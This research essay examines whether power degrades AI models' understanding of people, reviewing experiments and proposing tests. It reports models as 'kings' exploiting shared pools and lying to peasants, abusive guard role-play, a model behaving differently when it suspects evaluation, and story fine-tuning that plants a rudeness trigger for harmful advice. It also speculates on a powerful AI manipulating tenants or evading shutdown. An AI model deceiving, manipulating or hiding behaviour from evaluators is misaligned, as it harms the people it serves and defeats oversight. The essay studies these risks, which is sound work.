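*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on how models treat others. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they take money from the pool, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses and the game ends. The group can therefore take $60 each round, or $15 per copy, and the pool will return to $120.

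In one version, all four choose at the same time. In another, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what three "workers" took, but has the same $30 limit. In a third, a "king" also chooses last and can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king first announces the size of the pool to the "peasants", who can't check it. Borah tested eleven models and ran each version five times per model. For the six models reported in most detail, the pool lasted all 12 rounds in this many games:

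| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 30 | 27 | 14 | 7 | 4 |

The words "king" and "peasant" don't seem to cause the effect. When Borah replaced them with neutral labels in tests of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the results hardly changed.

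However, a king can ruin the pool partly because the rules let it take more, so the collapses don't show that power made the model care less. The boss version is a fairer comparison because everyone has the same limit. GPT-5 took more than its share of the sustainable amount in about 8% of its turns as one of four equals, and in every round as boss. But the pool survived all five games with GPT-5 as boss, so GPT-5 may have mainly taken what the workers left unused.

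Bad planning explains some of the collapses better than callousness does. With GPT-4o-mini as king, the pool collapsed in the first round and all four players together earned about $42. When the same model played among equals, each player earned about $258, so the king left itself worse off as well as the peasants. GPT-4o-mini was able to choose a sustainable amount, and did so on all 50 questions of a separate quiz when Borah asked it to, but it didn't use that ability during the game.

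The better kings may not have held back out of concern either. In the surviving games that Borah presents for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round, then took a large share once there was no future income to protect.

Borah also had two people classify 360 samples of the models' written reasoning as concerned with the group or with the model's own payoff. Players with less power mostly showed more concern for the group, though each percentage is based on only about ten samples. The change was clearest in GPT-5, which showed concern for the group in 80% of its reasoning as boss, 25% as king, and none as a king who could lie. But o3 showed more concern for the group as boss (83%) than as a worker (68%).

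Kings who could lie about the size of the pool misstated it in 108 of 115 rounds, and five of the six models mainly understated it. Understating the pool works only if the peasants believe the announcement and take less. The lying suggests that the kings used their power without much concern for others, but not that they failed to consider what others believed.

Borah compares the models with 19 human kings in the original experiment and finds that GPT-4o is the closest to them. But the paper reports that the human kings took an average of $18.16 from pools in which peasants had left an average of $13.41, and they could not have taken more than was there. At least one of these figures must measure something else, so the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it.

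Verbal abuse is another measure of how models treat those they have power over. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, had models play a guard and a prisoner who wanted either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. They generated 2,000 conversations with five models, but dropped two models because they swapped roles or broke the rules too often. For the other three, software that detects abusive language almost always rated the guard's messages as more toxic than the prisoner's. Some guards were abusive even when the instructions gave them no personality.

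An instruction to be abusive raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by about 25 percentage points, and an instruction to be respectful lowered it by about 12. As in Schmid Mast's experiment with egoistic and empathic leaders, how the role was framed mattered a good deal. But the guard was always told to maintain order and control, and there were no conversations between equals. The difference between guard and prisoner may therefore come from text about prison guards in the models' training data rather than from power in general.

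Results like these can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) studied the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split money with another. It questions whether earlier findings about models playing assigned characters are robust, and reports that sensitivity to the prompt remains a problem.

### Testing perspective-taking directly

None of these experiments measures whether a model in a powerful role becomes worse at working out what others know or feel, and no published experiment seems to. The closest is a small part of *SimpleToM* in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played characters including a law partner and a worker. GPT-4o did slightly worse as a worker than as a law partner on questions about what people knew, by less than three percentage points, and slightly better at predicting what they would do. But a law partner and a worker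 differ in education and expertise as well as power, and neither had any power over the people in the stories.

Larger changes are possible, at least in old models. In *PHAnToM*, Tan, Yeo and colleagues (2024) gave models personalities rather than positions of power. When Llama 2 played a Machiavellian (cold and manipulative) character, its score on judging who could answer a question fell by 33 points. GPT-3.5 changed much less. Real manipulators need to know what their victims know, so a fall that large may reflect how Llama 2 handled the role more than what manipulative people are like. The questions were yes-or-no, so the score could also have fallen because the character made the model say "no" more often.

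A direct test could give a model the restaurant email or false-belief stories under three role prompts. The first would tell the model that it manages the people in the story and decides their pay, and the second would tell it that one of them manages it. The third, a neutral prompt, would describe colleagues with no power over each other and serve the same purpose as the neutral essay.

Suppose the model gets 85% of questions right in the neutral role and 82% as manager. If each role answered different questions, researchers would need about 2,400 per role for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if they gave every role the same questions and looked only at those where the answer changed. If the manager role turned 5% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 600 questions would be enough. Each question would need a different story, since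 asking about one restaurant 600 times would mainly show how the model handles that restaurant.

The stories should be new, because models have probably read about the classic ones, and hard enough that a leading model doesn't get nearly all of them right. Questions about outdated photographs, which don't require reasoning about anyone's beliefs, would show whether any drop in accuracy was specific to understanding minds. Testing whether a model considers other people's thoughts and feelings without being asked would need a different task. For example, an employee could ask the model to change her shift and mention in passing that her father is in hospital, and researchers could check whether the reply takes this into account.

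### Role prompts and recall essays

A role prompt, like the recall essay, relies on words to create power. Nobody's pay depends on what a model "manager" decides, just as nobody depends on a student who is remembering his year as team captain. Either method can also fail to work. Tan and colleagues checked their prompts by giving the models a personality questionnaire, and one model, Falcon 7B, gave much the same answers whatever character it was told to play. If Falcon's test scores didn't change either, that wouldn't be evidence that character is irrelevant, because the prompts may not have changed its character.

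Participants who write the essay sometimes guess what the experimenter expects, and a model may do the same. Its training data probably includes descriptions of the experiments by Galinsky and others, so an instruction to imagine being a powerful manager, followed by a question about a sarcastic email, could reveal the purpose of the exercise. The model might then play an insensitive boss, or it might respond as if its own conduct were being tested and be more considerate than usual, which would hide a real effect.

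Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses this problem. It comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines leading models before release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of the episodes in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

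A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic looked for an effect by examining the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during audits of its behaviour. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% in earlier models. But Anthropic didn't report how far the behaviour changed or in which direction, so researchers can't correct for it. These figures also come from safety tests, and a model may be less likely to suspect a test when it is asked about a restaurant.

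Campedelli and colleagues have some evidence that recognising the set-up matters little. They told some of the models playing guards and prisoners that the study was inspired by the Stanford Prison Experiment, a 1971 study in which students playing guards mistreated those playing prisoners. Telling them this had only a minor effect on toxicity. But the other models may have recognised the set-up without being told, and all the models in the study were much weaker than Mythos 5.2.

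One remedy is to give a model control without mentioning power, much as Khademi and colleagues did with their lottery tickets. Borah's neutral version, in which "Agent D" moves last and may take what it likes, comes close. Researchers could add questions to that game about what the other players know and expect. The model might still infer that it was being tested, but it would have less evidence that the test was about power.

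### Making a model represent itself and others alike

The remaining counterpart, shared internal activity, has led to a training method. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) draws on the idea that people feel empathy because their brains represent themselves and others in partly the same way. The researchers trained models to process text about themselves and text about someone else more similarly, and tested whether this made the models more honest.

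They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the person. In one, the model intends to steal an item and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. Each prompt produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at a chosen layer of the model. If the lists are a₁ to aₙ and b₁ to bₙ, the quantity to reduce is their mean squared difference:

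((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²) / n

Training adjusts the model to make this number smaller. It never rewards an honest answer directly.

In the test scenario, the model's goal is to steal an expensive object. Bob wants it too and asks the model which room it is in. The answer counts as deception if it sends Bob to a different room, which holds a cheap object.

| Model | Before training | Told to be honest | After training |
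|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The reduction is large, but it doesn't necessarily mean the models cared more about Bob. A model recommending a room to itself would choose the one with the expensive object. If training makes it treat "Bob" more like "yourself", it will recommend the same room to Bob, perhaps because it no longer takes into account that he is a rival.

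Carauleanu and colleagues checked whether the models could still tell themselves from Bob, using a story in which the model and Bob had seen an object in different places. When asked where Bob thought the object was, Mistral and Gemma were still right every time. CalmeRys, whose deception fell the most, dropped from 100% to 95.2%. So the training left this simple form of perspective-taking mostly intact, though the drop in CalmeRys suggests that more overlap could weaken it.

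The effect didn't always carry over to new situations either. In a story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but Mistral still deceived him 99.7% of the time. There seems to be no published independent replication. *Artificial Empathy* (2026), which proposes a different approach, accepts that the method can produce behaviour that looks well-intentioned, but criticises it for being based mainly on intuition and for depending on correctly finding where a model represents itself and others.

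Researchers could use the same measurement to test whether power matters. They could give a model the manager, assistant and neutral prompts, then compare how far apart its activations are under each prompt for matched sentences about itself and about someone else. A larger gap in the manager role would be the closest equivalent to the weaker motor resonance that Hogeveen and colleagues reported in people who recalled having power. But the gap would be no better than motor resonance as a measure of understanding. To answer a false-belief question, a model has to keep what it knows separate from what the other person believes, so a larger gap might even help.

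## Would an AI have reason to model people less well as it gained power?

The models in these experiments had power only in a game or a prompt, so the results are weak evidence about an AI with lasting control over people's jobs, homes or money. For such an AI, we have to reason from how these systems work. Power might make an AI's picture of people worse in at least five ways. People might matter less to its goals, it might have to divide its computation among too many of them, they might stop telling it the truth, it might imitate the oblivious rulers in human writing, or further training might weaken its ability to understand people.

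Only the last of these removes an ability. A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Suppose a city uses a model to answer residents' letters and then gives it the job of allocating public housing. If nobody retrains it, its weights stay the same, and the same question in the same context produces the same answers with the same probabilities. The model can still recognise an angry letter, but the new job comes with different instructions and documents, and it may use that skill less there. Developers can confirm that the model still has the skill if a copy taken out of the new job correctly answers the questions the model used to answer.

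### When an AI no longer needs people

An AI that depends on people has to predict them. If it needs engineers to repair its data centre, it needs to know what would make them quit. Once robots do the repairs, being wrong about the engineers does it less harm, so it may put less effort into understanding them. Fiske made a similar point about bosses and employees, but the argument applies to any system, human or not, that uses its limited resources where they best serve its goals.

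*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, describes how such dependence could end. People who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. Advanced AI could do the work instead. Anthropic is discussing humans who use AI to take power, but an AI acting for itself wouldn't need these people's cooperation either, so it would lose the same reason to find out what they think.

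Whether the AI would stop predicting people depends on how much the predictions cost. Suppose five cents of computation per engineer lowers the chance that the engineer walks out from 3% to 2%, and a walkout costs $1,000. The prediction saves $10 on average, 200 times what it costs. If a robot can take over within the hour, so that a walkout costs only $2, the prediction saves two cents and isn't worth making. But if computation then becomes ten times cheaper, the prediction is worth making again. So the AI would have reason to stop only if people's importance to it fell faster than the cost of predicting them.

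A more basic problem is that this reasoning treats people only as means to the AI's goals. If the goal is to house people well, power gives the AI more reason to understand residents, because each mistake now hurts someone. Overbeck and Park's professors and judges, who remembered more about the people they had power over, likewise had tasks that required knowing them.

Researchers could test this route by having an AI plan repairs in two versions of a task. In the first, work stops unless the engineers accept the plan, and in the second, it goes ahead regardless. The plan affects the engineers equally in both. If this route exists, the AI should look up fewer facts about the engineers in the second version and predict their reactions less well. If it predicted them equally well in both versions once it was scored on those predictions, it would have had the ability but not been using it in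 the second version.

### Too many people at once

The housing model may have to handle 200,000 residents. If its total computation is fixed, each additional resident leaves less computation for the others, much as a ward manager with 25 nurses has less time for each than a manager with fewer. Limited resources are enough to cause this, so it can happen to an AI as well as to a person.

Software can escape the limit on attention more easily than a manager can. Anthropic notes that Claude can run as many copies at once, so attention to one resident need not take anything from another. AI can also respond much faster than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced replies averaging 294 words in under a second. An AI that gains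 power may also gain hardware, so it could have more computation for each person.

Copies only partly solve the problem, because something has to combine what they learn. A thousand copies can interview 200 residents each, but the copy that writes the plan will probably work from summaries. A summary showing that 12% of residents dislike the new bus route leaves out the man who needs the old one to get to dialysis. Copies may also share mistakes, because copies of one model tend to misread the same sort of person in the same way. Some of the errors of a thousand human interviewers would cancel out, since they misread people in different ways. Anthropic warns that Claude's errors can repeat across conversations.

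If overload is the cause, an AI should become less accurate about people as the number of people per unit of computation rises, even if it has no power over them. An experimenter could assign a model either 10 or 10,000 residents and have it either advise them or decide for them. If deciding made the model less accurate even with 10 residents, overload couldn't be the explanation.

### When people stop telling it the truth

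Suppose 30% of a town's residents object to a plan to close the swimming pool, and an AI asks all residents what they think. Some objectors tell it the plan is fine. If the AI only advises the council, 10% of objectors do this. If it rules the town and decides who gets permits, 70% do. It therefore hears objections from 27% of residents as an adviser (0.3 × 0.9) and from 9% as a ruler (0.3 × 0.3). It understands replies equally well in both roles, but fewer of the replies it gets as a ruler are honest.

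If the AI knows how often objectors keep quiet, it can correct for this. It divides the share of replies that object, h, by the share of objectors who speak up, s. Both 27/0.9 and 9/0.3 give the right answer, 30%. But dividing by a small number also magnifies chance errors. With n replies, the standard error of the corrected estimate is

√(h(1 − h) / n) / s

With 100 replies, the two positions compare as follows.

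| | Adviser | Ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors who speak up | 90% | 30% |
| Replies that object | 27% | 9% |
| Corrected estimate | 30% | 30% |
| Standard error | 4.9 points | 9.5 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 20% to 40% | 11% to 49% |

The ruler would need about 370 replies to match the adviser's precision, which is easy for a system that can hold hundreds of conversations at once. But even interviewing every resident wouldn't reduce the error from misjudging how many objectors keep quiet. If the ruler still assumed that 10% of them do, as was true when it was an adviser, it would estimate that 10% of the town objects. If it assumed 50%, its estimate would be 18%, and if it assumed 80%, its estimate would be 45%.

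The AI would also have trouble learning the true rate of objection, because the people who know it have a reason to hide it. Other residents may claim to object when they don't. If the AI compensates objectors, and a tenth of those who don't mind the closure complain anyway, objections rise from 9% to 16% of replies, and the AI can't tell from the total which are sincere. Anthropic warns that Claude typically can't verify what people claim about themselves and may be the target of deliberate deception, and people have more reason to deceive an AI that controls more of what they want.

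This route relies on human psychology only in the residents, so it could affect an AI that had no human weaknesses. However, a powerful AI might not have to rely on what people tell it. It could count how many residents use the pool, or compare its interviews with a secret ballot run by someone else. Reading residents' messages would work less well, because people who know that a ruler reads their messages will be careful there too. The AI would also have no reason to check unless it suspected that people were keeping quiet.

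To see whether this happens, researchers could have people discuss a plan with the same model, described either as only passing on comments or as deciding on their permits. A secret ballot would record what people really think of the plan. If they raised fewer objections when the model was said to decide on permits, but the ballots showed equal opposition under both descriptions, the model would be losing feedback because of its power. Researchers could then give both sets of transcripts to a copy of the model with no power. If that copy also underestimated the opposition among people who were told the model decides, the error would come from what people said rather than from how a powerful model reads it.

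### Would an AI inherit a human weakness for power?

The fourth route depends on humans in another way, because a model can act out an oblivious ruler only if people have behaved like one or written about one. Writers on AI disagree about whether findings on powerful humans apply to AI through this route.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that corruption by power is a specific evolved adaptation with its own circuits in the brain. On his account, our ancestors sincerely believed they were seizing power for the good of the tribe, then used it for themselves, and so left more descendants. He thought power could no more corrupt a Friendly AI, one built to have good goals, than make it "bleed red blood".

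The argument is sound about selfishness, since a program doesn't acquire an evolved human trait by being in charge. But power could still lead an AI to misread people in ways that don't depend on a human trait. For example, an AI could stop understanding the people of a frightened town without being corrupted.

It is also less convincing for a model trained on human writing. Roger Dearnaley's *Why Aligning an LLM Is Hard and How to Make It Easier* argues that such training distils human intelligence into the model. Humans evolved to ask what is in it for themselves and their relatives, so a model that learns to imitate them may pick up that drive without having the genes for it. Dearnaley also thinks that this training gives models a deep understanding of human values. If he is right about both, we have more reason to worry that a powerful model will be selfish than that it will misunderstand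 people.

A contributor to the online discussion *Notes on the Psychology of Power* suggests that an AI might come to exploit weaker people without inheriting a tendency to do so. If exploiting them benefits the powerful more than cooperating with them, evolution could have shaped humans to take advantage of that, and an AI might reach the same conclusion by calculation. Corrupt human rulers would then be relevant to AI even if Yudkowsky is right about biology. But this argument also concerns how an AI would treat people rather than how well it would understand them, and exploiting people usually requires knowing what they want or fear.

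Vijjini and colleagues found a little evidence that models copy people's habits around power, mainly in their use of pronouns. Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". But there may be little real obliviousness for models to copy, so they may learn it more from stories about rulers.

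### Can a model pick up a trait from stories?

*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that stories about humans can change how an AI assistant behaves. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person helps another. In some, the person asking for help suddenly becomes insulting, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. When 100 of the stories were like this, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who turned rude and in none with polite users. After training on only the harmless stories, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

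The model learned to behave well until the trigger appeared, even in conversations about topics the stories hadn't covered. In principle, it could learn in the same way to be attentive until it is promoted. In another experiment, the trait was never stated. Characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they disliked the work, and a model trained on those stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks. Stories about officials who gradually stop looking up from their desks might therefore be enough to teach a model to become less attentive as it gains power, even if no narrator mentions the change.

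The same research also gives a reason to doubt this route, because the assistant picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters had one odd habit and dismissive characters had another, it mostly adopted the helpful characters' habit. A sneering tyrant should therefore have little influence on a polite assistant. A kind, competent mayor who slowly loses touch with the town would be a more dangerous example. But when a prompt made the model dismissive, it picked up more from the dismissive characters, so an instruction to rule harshly might bring out habits that the ordinary assistant doesn't show.

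Other research helps explain why training a model to be a helpful assistant might not remove such characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that developers form the assistant from fragments of many people in the training text, so it inherits whatever values those fragments contain. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that, in one model, the patterns of internal activity associated with particular character traits appeared within the first 0.22% of initial training. Later training changed how the model expressed the traits but did not erase the patterns. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a model may rarely show a trait by default but show it strongly when prompted to.

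That last point is also the main objection to calling the fourth route a loss of understanding. A model playing an oblivious king still has the ability to play a perceptive one, and a sentence in the prompt might be enough to make it switch. Human writing also includes many shrewd rulers who survive by reading everyone around them, so it isn't obvious which kind a model would imitate.

A fair test would use two sets of stories about likeable officials, who notice less about other people after a promotion in one set and more in the other. Researchers would train a copy of the model on each set, then give both copies control over something people want without using words such as "ruler" or "boss". If each copy changed in the same way as the officials in its stories, that would show that a model can learn this kind of change from stories. To show that ordinary training text has the same effect,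 researchers would also have to find the change in a model trained on neither set.

### When further training wears the skill away

An AI's weights can change if training continues after it is put in charge. Suppose developers spend months training the housing model to forecast rents and schedule repairs, and score it only on cost, so it gets no reward for recognising that a tenant is ashamed of her debts. Adjustments that improve the forecasts may damage whatever the model used to recognise shame, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A long-serving boss can lose the same skill through lack of practice, but the model keeps it until new training overwrites it.

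*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes something similar. A model that has only learned to predict text adapts to whoever is speaking, so it can continue a sulky teenager's messages in a sulky way. Training it to be an assistant removes much of this flexibility by giving it largely the same personality in every context. Later training can therefore weaken one skill connected with understanding people. But writing like a teenager is different from judging how a teenager feels, and this loss came from training a model to help people rather than to ignore them.

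Forgetting isn't specific to power. A bookkeeping program with no power could forget too if developers trained it the same way, and the housing model could keep its understanding of tenants if its score included their reactions. Power would matter only if it affected the training, for example if tenants had no way to make anyone fix a system that misunderstood them.

This is the easiest of the five routes to check. Developers can save a copy of the model before the new training, then give both versions fresh questions about what people know and feel. Both should be told to answer as accurately as possible. If the newer version does worse, developers can show it a few dozen examples. A quick recovery would suggest that the training had suppressed the skill rather than destroyed it.

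### Reasons to keep predicting people

A capable AI would also have reasons to keep predicting people accurately, even if its goals were entirely selfish. Unless its control is complete, people can switch it off, sabotage its equipment or take its owners to court, and it can avoid this more easily if it knows who is likely to try. Giving up the skill may also save little computing power. If models reason about beliefs with general-purpose mechanisms, as Sahin and colleagues found in one mid-sized model, an AI would still need those mechanisms for other work.

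Influencing people doesn't seem to require depending on them either. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after the conversation. The AI, which needed nothing from them, moved their ratings 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1). The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus based on how much they changed people's minds.

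In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

This doesn't show that the AI understood people better than the humans did. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than coached debaters. The limit cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The human persuaders did no better when they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than when they relied on facts. An AI that can win arguments by making many claims may need to know less about the person it is talking to.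 The researchers had also told it to persuade, so the result doesn't show whether a powerful AI would pay attention to people unprompted.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. To maintain support, an AI would probably have to keep talking to people, which would give it a continuing reason to know what they thought.

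### Understanding people without caring about them

An AI whose picture of people stayed accurate could still treat them badly. Suppose the housing model correctly predicts that a tenant will sign whatever she is given when she comes home from a night shift. If its goal is to help her, it can send the new lease on her day off and suggest that she get advice. If its goal is to get her to accept a bad lease, it can send it at seven in the morning, just after her shift. Both plans rely on the same prediction, so testing how well the model understands her wouldn't show which one it would choose.

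To help Claude avoid manipulating people, Anthropic advises it to be suspicious of any attempt to influence someone that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects would upset the person if they found out. Following that advice requires predicting what would upset them, and a manipulator needs the same prediction to know what to hide.

The difference matters when people try to fix a powerful AI that is doing harm. If the AI that rules the town wants residents to be happy but thinks only 10% of them object to closing the pool, a secret ballot could change its decision. If it doesn't care what they want, it only learns from the ballot how much resistance to expect, and better information could make it more dangerous.

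Concern could still affect how much an AI understands. An AI that cares about people has a reason to learn about them even after it stops needing them, which would fit Côté's finding that concern for others is associated with accuracy mainly among the powerful. An indifferent AI would have reason to keep track only of what affects its plans. It might predict exactly which residents will chain themselves to the pool gates and have no idea that an old man who won't protest has swum there every morning since his wife died. A test for this kind of loss would have to include questions about both kinds of residents, because an AI that had come to attend only to resistance could still do very well on questions about who will resist.
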